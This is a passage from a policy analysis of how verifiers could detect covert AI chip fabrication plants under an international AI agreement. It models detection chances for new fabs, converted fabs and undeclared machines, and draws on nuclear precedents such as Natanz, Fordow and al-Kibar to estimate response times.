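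There are decent reasons for that belief. A fab is far bigger than Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge hall, employs more people, and depends on machines that few companies can make. The Guanlan plants were also discovered fairly quickly, although Huawei did not hide them as a treaty violator would. For a reader who finds these reasons unconvincing, 44% is the better starting point.

### Which inputs matter most

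The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The last two rows keep the original hazards but use the low and high construction schedules of three and nine years, with process qualification counted as part of the ramp.

| Change | Found before volume production | Found at least two years before | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 48% | 23 months |
| Construction hazard halved | 73% | 36% | 18 months |
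| Installation hazard halved | 71% | 41% | 17 months |
| Ramp hazard halved | 70% | 48% | 23 months |
| All three hazards halved | 53% | 28% | 3 months |
| All three hazards doubled | 95% | 73% | 33 months |
| Three-year schedule | 65% | 18% | 10 months |
| Nine-year schedule | 96% | 92% | 73 months |

Halving the estimate for any one of the three hazards lowers the chance of discovery by only five to eight percentage points. An error that affects all three matters a great deal more. It is also more likely, because a state that can keep its builders quiet can probably keep its engineers quiet too, and an intelligence service with no sources in the country will lack them at every stage.

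The warning time depends most on how long the fab takes to build. A slower build gives verifiers more years to find the fab before it produces chips. Build time is also easier to study than how long a fab would stay hidden, because companies publish their schedules. An analyst with a month to improve the estimate could usefully spend much of it finding out whether the state already has a working process and a stock of machines.

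Halving the ramp hazard lowers the chance of discovery before volume production the most, but it leaves the median warning time unchanged because the median fab is found before the ramp begins. Watching construction sites and equipment sales is therefore more useful for early warning. Informants inside running fabs mostly help to catch those that were missed earlier.

Uncertainty about the hazards also makes long concealment more likely than the central case implies. Suppose an analyst thinks the three hazards are equally likely to be all half, all equal to, or all double the values in the example. The average chance of discovery before volume production is then 75%, close to the central case's 78%. But if the ramp hazard continues afterwards, the chance that the fab is still hidden two years into volume production rises from 10% to 14%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the case with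 halved hazards.

### How much compute exists at discovery

A state may still have too few chips to be dangerous when its fab is discovered late. The table assumes that the hazard stays at its ramp value of 0.4 a year during volume production, and covers the 5 nm-class and 7 nm lines described earlier, with the same steady 18-month ramp. The totals ignore packaging losses and later chip failures.

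| Time of discovery | Chance that the fab is still hidden | 5 nm-class line, H100e made | 7 nm line, H100e made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the ramp | 41% | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway through the ramp | 30% | 104,000 | 13,000 |
| Start of volume production | 22% | 830,000 | 100,000 |
| One year later | 15% | 2.5 million | 310,000 |
| Two years later | 10% | 4.2 million | 510,000 |

Verifiers find 59% of fabs before production starts, so the median stock at discovery is zero. But the average stock is about 1.1 million H100e for the better line and 140,000 for the weaker one, and a few fabs that stay hidden for years account for most of it. A government deciding how much to spend on verification can learn more from the average and the long tail than from the median.

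The chance of discovering the fab before it reaches a threshold of 500,000 H100e is 75% for the 5 nm-class line and 90% for the 7 nm line. The 5 nm-class line passes the threshold about three months before its ramp ends, while the 7 nm line passes it almost two years after its ramp ends. The median warning is 20 months for the 5 nm-class line and nearly four years for the 7 nm line. For a state without EUV machines, poor yields would thus give verifiers more extra time than any plausible improvement in surveillance.

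The fab will also contain unfinished chips, which an inspector's count of finished chips would miss. A wafer takes three to four months to process, so a fab running at full rate holds 15,000 to 20,000 wafers. If the state keeps the fab running after discovery, those wafers will become another 420,000 to 560,000 H100e on the 5 nm-class line, or 50,000 to 70,000 on the 7 nm line.

### Starting from a fab that already exists

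A state with its own chip industry has options that are less visible than a new building. It could convert a declared fab from making older chips to running a forbidden process. It could also install undeclared machines in a declared fab that already runs an advanced process, and send the extra chips to a secret programme.

Both options skip construction. In the example above, verifiers found a third of new fabs during construction, each at least two and a half years before volume production. Neither option can give that much warning, even if somebody notices on the first day.

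For the comparison, suppose conversion takes six months of installation and an 18-month ramp. Suppose adding machines to a working process takes three months of installation and a six-month ramp, since the engineers only have to match them to a line that already runs. For both, the hazard of detection is 0.3 a year during installation and 0.2 a year during the ramp. These rates are lower than for a new fab because the site has an innocent reason to receive machines, employ engineers and use electricity. The table assumes that verifiers have only their intelligence services.

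| | New fab | Converted fab | Undeclared machines in a declared fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to volume production | 4½ years | 2 years | 9 months |
| Found before volume production | 78% | 36% | 16% |
| Found at least a year before | 67% | 22% | Impossible |
| 7 nm line's output at the median discovery | None | 350,000 H100e | 560,000 H100e |

About half of the fall from 78% to 36% comes from the shorter schedule. If converted fabs were as conspicuous in each remaining stage as new ones, verifiers would find 57% of them in time. The rest of the fall comes from the cover that a legal factory provides.

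The last row is the most worrying. Under these assumptions, a typical conversion stays hidden for more than a year after it reaches volume production, and undeclared machines stay hidden for about two and a half years. That is long enough for even a line with poor yields to accumulate a serious stock of chips. The hazards are guesses, but doubling them for undeclared machines would still give verifiers only a 30% chance of discovering them before volume production.

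How a site's boundaries are drawn also matters. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's two connected buildings "effectively one fab", although American rules treat them separately. An agreement that counted machines building by building would have the same weakness, because it would treat such a fab as two.

A state might not need extra machines. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month could report 45,000 and keep the other 5,000. The first undeclared chips would be ready in about four months, and the site would look the same from outside.

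A secret AI chip line could hide among a large amount of other advanced logic production. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the world's production of advanced logic chips, measured by value. The rest went into phones, computers and other products, and many of the production lines that made those chips could make AI processors instead. The same four companies used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. A secret line inside a legal logic fab is therefore easy to overlook, but its chips would still need memory and packaging from a much smaller part of the industry, unless the state had stockpiled memory and had its own packaging plant.

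### What a treaty adds to intelligence

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare their fabs, requires toolmakers to report every sale, and lets inspectors visit declared fabs and demand to see suspicious sites. For a new fab, these measures help most early on, because verifiers can ask to enter an unexplained building or ask where a missing machine went. If the agreement doubles the hazard to 0.4 during construction and 1.0 during installation, and raises it to 0.6 during the ramp, the chance of discovery before volume production rises from 78% to 93%.

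Inspections matter much more for the other two routes. If inspectors visit at random times, on average f times a year, and each visit has a chance p of exposing the violation, inspections add f × p to the annual hazard. For example, four visits a year, each with a 30% chance of exposing the violation, add 1.2.

| Route | Intelligence alone | With inspections, 30% chance per visit | With inspections, 5% chance per visit |
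|---|---|---|---|
| Converted fab | 36% | 94% | 57% |
| Undeclared machines in a declared fab | 16% | 66% | 28% |

The difference between the last two columns depends largely on how much access inspectors have. Inspectors who can examine wafers, check machine logs and compare the number of machines with an inventory could plausibly reach 30%, while those on a guided tour might not reach 5%. Cleanrooms contain many commercial secrets, so a government that has done nothing wrong could still object to close inspection.

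The calculation assumes that each visit is independent, which overstates the inspectors' chance of success. If they fail to recognise a disguised line on the first visit, they may fail for the same reason on the fifth. If inspectors have a 30% chance per visit of detecting half of all conversions and no chance of detecting the other half, the overall chance of detecting a converted fab falls from 94% to 65%. Varying the methods from visit to visit would help more than adding visits.

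Baker has the most detailed published list of methods, written to show that close analogues already exist in nuclear arms control. In his hypothetical treaty, states declare their chipmaking machines as well as their advanced AI chips. He matches methods to three kinds of cheating:

- **Undeclared fabs.** States use satellites and other intelligence to look for construction, monitor what fab suppliers sell, and call for inspections of suspicious sites.
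- **Undeclared machines in declared fabs.** Inspectors look for extra machines and check the building against its declared layout to find secret rooms. They also monitor purchases and watch what passes through the gates.
- **Under-reported production.** Instruments on the machines or their power supply record how much they process, and inspectors compare this with purchases of materials and shipments of chips.

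The last two depend heavily on access to the site, while the first depends mostly on intelligence and sales records. The nuclear record supports that division. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. Tips from intelligence agencies wholly or mainly prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and the one in Iraq followed its defeat in war. The agency's ordinary procedures started none of them. Under its older agreements, the agency could ask for special inspections, but it seldom did because governments expected it to have credible evidence of a violation first. A right to inspect suspicious fabs would do little to raise the detection hazard if it were equally awkward to use.

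AI verifiers would also lack swab sampling, one of nuclear inspectors' best tools. Centrifuges that enrich uranium release particles with a distinctive composition, which inspectors can collect with swabs. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. An inspector who visits an empty room in a fab may learn very little about the chips made there last year.

Setting up the system also takes time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that states could arrange inspections of fabs within a year, but that tracking the main parts of the supply chain, from raw materials to EUV machines, would take one to three years. If a state began to cheat on the day of signing and inspections started a year later, the chance of catching a conversion before volume production would fall from 94% to 81%. The chance of catching a line that uses undeclared machines would stay at 16%, because the line would reach volume production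 three months before the first inspection. One remedy is to count machines and start inspections before the limits take effect.

A careful violator that could choose among all three routes would take the one that verifiers are least likely to discover in time, so we should quote the figure for that route rather than the one for a new fab. On these numbers, that route is always undeclared machines, with a 16% chance of discovery under intelligence alone and 66% under a treaty with good inspections. The state might still prefer a new fab if it wanted more capacity than it could hide in a legal fab, or if it had no advanced fab already.

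Existing proposals differ on the measures that would help detect a covert fab. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections, two include export controls on fab equipment, and none includes both. Tracking a fab's declared output would not account for undeclared chips.

### What researchers expect

Most people who have written about covert chip production expect it to fail or be discovered. Scher and Thiergart write that building a chip supply chain covertly "appears very difficult", and that international rules with whistleblower programmes might be enough to detect one. MIRI, the group behind the draft treaty, argues that the concentrated supply chain is fairly easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret. It expects monitoring to account for effectively all newly made chips.

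This argument is strongest for a state that has to build everything from scratch. It applies less to a state that already has logic fabs, memory plants and toolmakers, which would only have to hide part of what it does. Scher and Thiergart report low confidence in most of their feasibility ratings, and they assume that governments want verification as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

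Koopmanschap and Barten expect covert fabs to become feasible as violations require less compute, since a smaller and simpler fab would then be enough. But they think a covert fab would be easier to find than a hidden data centre capable of the same violation, so verifiers would have trouble finding data centres first. This is convincing for new fabs, but it may not hold for a few extra machines in a legal fab, which would need no new building. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would help in both cases.

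The AI Futures Project is also optimistic, but mostly about detecting covert AI projects rather than covert fabs. Its Plan A scenario relies on agreements with a small number of companies and factories. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains, the United States and China would tell them to send chips only to licensed customers and would post inspectors to check. The group estimates that governments could also track down 98.5% of existing chips. It is very confident that nobody would be running a covert project by 2040 in the scenario, because verifiers would have reliable lie detectors and could audit AI systems without learning their secrets. It thinks a project with 500,000 H100e would very likely be discovered even without those inventions, though it is less sure of this.

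These figures concern chips that a state diverts before a deal, so they can't be used directly as hazards for a fab. The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026) also says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. According to the discussion below it, the median estimate of 1.5 million diverted H100e doesn't yet allow for detection. A project supplied by a fab should be easier to find than one supplied by a hoard, because it has to hide a factory as well as its data centres, but it can also keep growing.

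Other researchers doubt that states can rely so heavily on intelligence. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), argue that states should not expect intelligence about AI programmes to be reliable, mutual or politically useful. Security practices change, so a good source may be lost, and a government that discovers a violation may keep quiet to protect its methods. They conclude that intelligence can support inspections and declarations but cannot replace them in agreements that regulate AI development.

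Their main reason is that nobody can tell from outside what a data centre is computing. This problem applies fully to a legal fab with a forbidden production line inside, but only partly to an undeclared fab, which is a violation whatever it makes and which a photograph can help to expose. Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about the supply chain itself, where they think a few governments could exert a great deal of control at ASML and TSMC.

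They also question how far whistleblowers can be relied on, because when the stakes are high a state can employ only people it trusts and keep inspectors away from anyone who has seen a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), likewise lists whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as useful layers of verification but calls the effectiveness of each unclear. According to the paper, the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The paper is about hidden data centres, but the point also applies to covert fabs.

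It also gives a way to check the hazards. If 1,000 people know enough to expose a fab, a ramp hazard of 0.4 from leaks alone would require each of them to have a one in 2,500 chance of exposing it each year. If the state divides the work so that only 200 people understand it, the required chance rises to one in 500. The secret EUV project in Shenzhen stayed out of the news for about six years even though it had thousands of engineers, which is a reason to side with the doubters. Whistleblowers may well expose a covert fab, but a verifier should not count on them to do so before the fab reaches volume production.

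The optimists and the doubters both want inspections, and both regard the narrow supply chain as the verifiers' main advantage. They disagree about how much a system without close access could detect. The doubters have the better case when it comes to existing fabs, and the optimists when it comes to new ones.

### If a state makes its own machines

Detection therefore depends heavily on toolmakers, and China is trying to stop relying on foreign ones. A requirement to report sales helps much less if the seller belongs to the state that is cheating. Chinese firms have begun to make immersion DUV machines in small numbers, and a prototype EUV machine exists. If China succeeds in replacing foreign tools, the installation stage would lose much of the evidence that makes it the most revealing stage in the example.

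Chinese machines would make a covert fab harder to find mainly once they work as well as foreign ones, because for now they would also slow the fab down. Suppose that using them cuts the installation hazard from 0.5 to 0.2 under intelligence alone, but adds nine months to installation and six to the ramp. The chance of discovery before volume production is then 79%, almost the same as without them, because the extra time offsets the lower hazard. If the machines caused no delay, it would be 70%. Under the treaty, where the installation hazard falls from 1.0 to 0.3, the chance is 92% with the delay and 86% without it.

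The timing is disputed. McGuire (2025) testified to a US House of Representatives committee that China still lagged behind the leaders in both advanced chips and the equipment to make them. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that China has overstated breakthroughs in chipmaking equipment before.

But CNAS considers China's easy access to older lithography machines the more serious threat, since these can still make advanced AI chips. AEI, another Washington think tank, goes further in *The Lithography Loophole*, arguing that Huawei will be able to print huge quantities of advanced chips unless the United States and its allies restrict sales, upgrades and servicing of DUV machines. Both organisations want tighter export controls and have an interest in stressing the danger, and SMIC's poor yields suggest that production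 on that scale is some way off. Still, a covert fab could use machines already in China, without ordering new ones or relying on domestic copies.

This makes stockpiled foreign machines a harder problem for verifiers than Chinese ones, at least for the next few years. Stockpiled machines reduce the evidence without slowing the fab. With an installation hazard of 0.2 and no delay, a new fab equipped from storage has the same 70% chance of discovery as one with perfect domestic machines, and it could start now. If the stockpile also shortened installation to six months, the chance of discovery would fall to 67% and the whole schedule would shrink to four years.

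Toolmakers' old records could recover some of the lost evidence. ASML and its competitors know how many machines they delivered and where they first installed them, and many machines still need spare parts and servicing. The parties to an agreement could begin by matching those records to the machines on the floor of each declared fab, and treat any missing machines as grounds for an inspection. The records would be less complete for second-hand machines and for purchases through intermediaries. Such gaps can be large. In Epoch AI's work on chip smuggling, documented cases cover less than half of the central estimate of what was smuggled. An inventory of lithography machines should be more complete, because they are much bigger and far fewer than chips.

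## How much warning is enough to act on

A positive lead time only helps if governments can use it. After an intelligence service becomes confident that it has found a covert fab, governments still have to confirm the finding, decide what to do, and carry out a response that works. The warning is long enough if

L > confirmation + decision + response

Suppose an intelligence service identifies a new fab 23 months before volume production, the median in the staged estimate. If confirmation takes six months, the decision takes three and the response takes nine, governments need 18 months and have five to spare. If the service first withholds the finding for six months to protect a source, the response is finished a month after volume production begins.

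Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar test to a country that secretly resumes AI development during a pause. Detection and response together must take less time than the country needs to catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's scenario, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two, because both countries' compute keeps growing. Detection after ten months would leave two months to respond at the start of the pause, but would come too late a year later. The figures are illustrative, but a covert fab poses the same problem, since the number of chips needed for a dangerous system falls as algorithms improve.

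### How long governments took in four nuclear cases

The table covers three of the enrichment plants and a reactor Syria built at al-Kibar. The reactor is included only to show the speed of the response.

| Site | Intelligence confidence | Production or construction stopped | Interval | How long the stop lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahuta | Early 1979 | Never | None | None |
| Natanz | Mid-2002 | November 2003 | About 17 months | Just over 2 years |
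| Fordow | First half of 2009 | January 2016 | 6½ to 7 years | Almost 4 years |
| Al-Kibar | April 2007 | September 2007 | 5 months | Permanently |

The United States responded to Kahuta within months by cutting off most aid to Pakistan in April 1979. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. Aid resumed in the early 1980s while the plant kept running. Washington did not cut it off again over the nuclear programme until 1990, by which time Pakistan had enough uranium for a bomb. The United States had four to seven years of warning but put arming the Afghan resistance ahead of stopping the plant.

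At Natanz, confirmation took about eight months and the talks that led to a suspension took another nine. Iran resumed enrichment there in 2006, after the talks failed. The United Nations then imposed sanctions, but Iran kept expanding the plant.

Inspectors confirmed Fordow within months, yet it began enriching uranium in December 2011, more than two years later. A 2015 agreement halted enrichment there for a planned 15 years, but the United States left the agreement in 2018 and Iran resumed enrichment at the plant in November 2019. American aircraft bombed it on 22 June 2025, about 16 years after American intelligence became confident of its purpose.

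The response to al-Kibar was much faster. According to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American analysts had seen signs of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea for years and had found an unexplained building in satellite images. Thin outer walls and a false roof disguised its shape. The analysts learned that it was a reactor only in spring 2007, from photographs taken inside.

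Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) reproduces an account by Michael Hayden, then CIA director, who said that a team began working overtime on the case in April 2007. The team tested and rejected other explanations, such as a power station or a water treatment plant. Lewis, who runs the site, is wary of an agency's flattering account of its own work, but other sources support the dates. In *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, Abrams recalls Israel's intelligence chief presenting the evidence at the White House in May. On 13 July President George W. Bush told Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he preferred diplomacy, and on 6 September Israel destroyed the reactor.

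Israel's leaders would not bomb a running reactor because of the radiation, so their deadline for a strike depended on how quickly Syria built it, according to Israel Hayom's *After decade of silence Israel confirms it hit Syrian nuclear site* (2018). American officials thought the reactor could start at any time after early August, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing first. The deadline came well before any meaningful output, since Syria would still have had to run the reactor and extract plutonium from its fuel.

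Long warnings gave governments time to try mild measures and let other problems take priority. Action was also harder to justify legally, because Pakistan had broken no treaty by building Kahuta and Iran insisted that it had a right to enrich uranium. An AI agreement that clearly banned undeclared fabs would remove the legal difficulty, but a long warning would still leave governments time to delay. Four cases can't prove that a short deadline produces action. Al-Kibar was also a single exposed building in a country without nuclear weapons, and Israel considered it a threat to its existence.

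### What different response times would mean for a fab

The next table applies these delays to the earlier estimates to give the chance of finding a fab early enough to finish responding before volume production begins. "Good inspections" means four visits a year, each with a 30% chance of exposing the violation.

| Months needed after detection | New fab, intelligence alone | New fab, with a treaty | Converted fab, good inspections | Undeclared machines, good inspections |
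|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 93% | 94% | 66% |
| 6 | 73% | 91% | 88% | 31% |
| 12 | 67% | 88% | 77% | Impossible |
| 18 | 59% | 83% | 53% | Impossible |
| 24 | 48% | 73% | Impossible | Impossible |

A government that acted as fast as Israel did in 2007 would be close to the six-month row, and one that moved at the pace of the diplomacy over Natanz would be close to the 18-month row. At the 18-month pace, verifiers would still catch most new fabs in time, but they would have no chance of catching undeclared machines in a declared fab soon enough. A response as slow as the one at Fordow would be too late for every route in the table.

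A chance of discovery well below 100% can deter a state from cheating. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is just enough to make cheating unattractive, because a state that is caught ends up in a race it would rather have avoided. Good inspections and a six-month response would give almost the same chance, 31%, of finding undeclared machines in time. But Gan's payoffs are assumptions, and a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which is too often for anyone who thinks a single violation could be catastrophic.

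### Confirming the purpose of a suspected fab

Inspectors would find it hard to confirm that an empty building was a fab. They might see a vibration-resistant floor and an unusually large air-handling system, which suggest chipmaking but not what kind. Once machines arrive, inspectors can use their models and serial numbers to learn more about what the fab could make and where the machines came from. After production starts, they can take wafers and finished chips for analysis. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits to check a fab's capacity and look for unauthorised production.

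How much proof inspectors need depends on the treaty's wording. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers plants that are "producing or potentially producing AI chips". Inspectors could therefore act before a plant made its first AI chip, although the draft leaves the exact definitions to an annex.

Under the draft agreement, a government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. If the explanation fails, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the government must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave. The 24-hour deadline is short enough for inspecting a fab, because staff could remove wafers and records in that time but could not empty the building.

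The weak point is the inspection order, which requires consensus on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China. Unless the accused government has to recuse itself, it could block an inspection of its own territory. The two sides must also agree on the inspectors.

A delay can give a state time to destroy evidence. Five weeks after the Israeli strike, Syria blew up the remains of the reactor building, and by late October 2007 it had buried the debris. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the site was "very likely" a reactor, according to WGBH's *Israel acknowledges having bombed a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007* (2018). If Israel had waited for that conclusion, the reactor could have run for years.

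### Stopping a fab after it has been confirmed

Many proposals say little about what should happen after detection. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their comparison ends there. MIRI's draft is much more explicit. The council can demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. If there is credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence in violation of the agreement, other parties may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Under the draft, these are a last resort, and except in emergencies governments should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

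Under the draft, parties would also agree not to retaliate against a justified strike. That promise would be hard to rely on if the target were China, which has nuclear weapons and is one of the few states that could plausibly build an advanced fab in secret. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when others bombed their nuclear sites. Against China, economic pressure and cutting off supplies are more realistic than a strike.

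Strikes can also leave governments knowing less than before. American estimates of how far the June 2025 attacks set Iran back ranged from a few months to about two years. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Iran had not let inspectors back into the bombed sites and that its highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for. Nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

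Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the 2025 attacks began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A strike on a fab that had already shipped chips could create a similar gap in knowledge, because the chips would be elsewhere and the inspectors would probably have to leave.

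Cutting off supplies works best before the machines arrive, because a fab can't make chips without lithography machines. Under MIRI's draft, every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment needs the council's consensus, so any member could block further legal deliveries immediately. Later in the project, the effect of a cutoff depends on how good the production line is.

Suppose governments stop all machine deliveries halfway through the 18-month ramp. Wafer starts stay at half the planned 5,000 a month, but engineers keep improving the yield on schedule.

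| | Months from the cut-off to 500,000 H100e | Without a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm-class line | 8 | 6 |
| 7 nm line | 60 | 32 |

The cut-off gains more than two years against the weak line but less than two months against the better one. Stopping spare parts and servicing as well would reduce output further as machines broke down, but nobody has published a good estimate of how quickly. SMIC made progress at 7 nm despite losing foreign help, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming a fast decline.

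Withholding high-bandwidth memory could work faster, because processors without it are of limited use for many AI tasks. Cutting off supply would do little against a state with a stockpile like the one Chinese firms built up in 2024, so finding out how much memory the state has in storage would be a useful early step after detection.

In Gan's model, the other country instead responds by resuming its own AI development, which protects its position without interfering with the violator's project. It could do this quickly and without anyone's permission, but doing so restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

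### Early alarms and false alarms

Governments can gain time by acting on weaker evidence, but they will then accuse more innocent states. Suppose verifiers are watching 100 large unexplained buildings, one of which is a covert fab. During construction, their test has an 80% chance of flagging the fab but also flags 10% of the other buildings. It produces about 11 alarms, and only about 7% of them are correct. A year later, orders for machines have made the evidence clearer, and the test flags only 1% of the innocent buildings. Now about 45% of alarms are correct, but the verifiers have lost a year of warning.

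Whether 7% is enough depends on the response. If acting on a correct alarm brings a benefit B, and acting on a false one has a cost C, acting is worthwhile when the probability p that the alarm is correct satisfies

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 50 in arbitrary units, an inspection that costs 1 is worthwhile above a probability of 2%, a supply cut-off that costs 10 above 17%, and a military strike that costs 100 above 67%. The early alarm would therefore justify only an inspection, while the later one would justify cutting off supplies but not a strike. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, enough to check all 11 early alarms, though inspections of suspected data centres would use some of the same quota.

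The United States and Israel had different thresholds for attacking al-Kibar. American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found the programme's other parts. TradeArabia's *Bush 'considered attack on Syrian facility'* reports that Bush told Olmert he could not justify an attack without firmer backing from his intelligence agencies. Israel shared much of the same intelligence but attacked because it saw far more danger in failing to stop a real weapons programme. Parties to an AI agreement could disagree in the same way about a building they know is a fab if they cannot prove what its chips are for.

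False alarms have happened. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant in tunnels at Kumchang-ri. After months of negotiation and a promise of food aid, American visitors entered in May 1999 and found the tunnels empty. The mistake wasted some money and goodwill. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States and Britain justified partly by alleging a nuclear programme that had ended in 1991, did far more harm. It also made later accusations harder to believe, so false accusations can harm others besides the accused state.

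Even an inspection has drawbacks that governments may dispute. Daley warns that better access also makes spying easier. He also expects opponents of an agreement to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification cannot work.

Daley's own example is secret training runs, where late detection is especially bad because a state can copy a finished model. Late detection does less harm with chips, because a state cannot copy them at will and verifiers may still find and disable them after they leave the fab. But his remedies apply to both. He proposes a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences such as closer inspection or loss of market access. He wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. Agreeing in advance would also shorten the decision after an alarm. In the example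 at the start of this section, cutting it from three months to one would leave seven months to spare instead of five.
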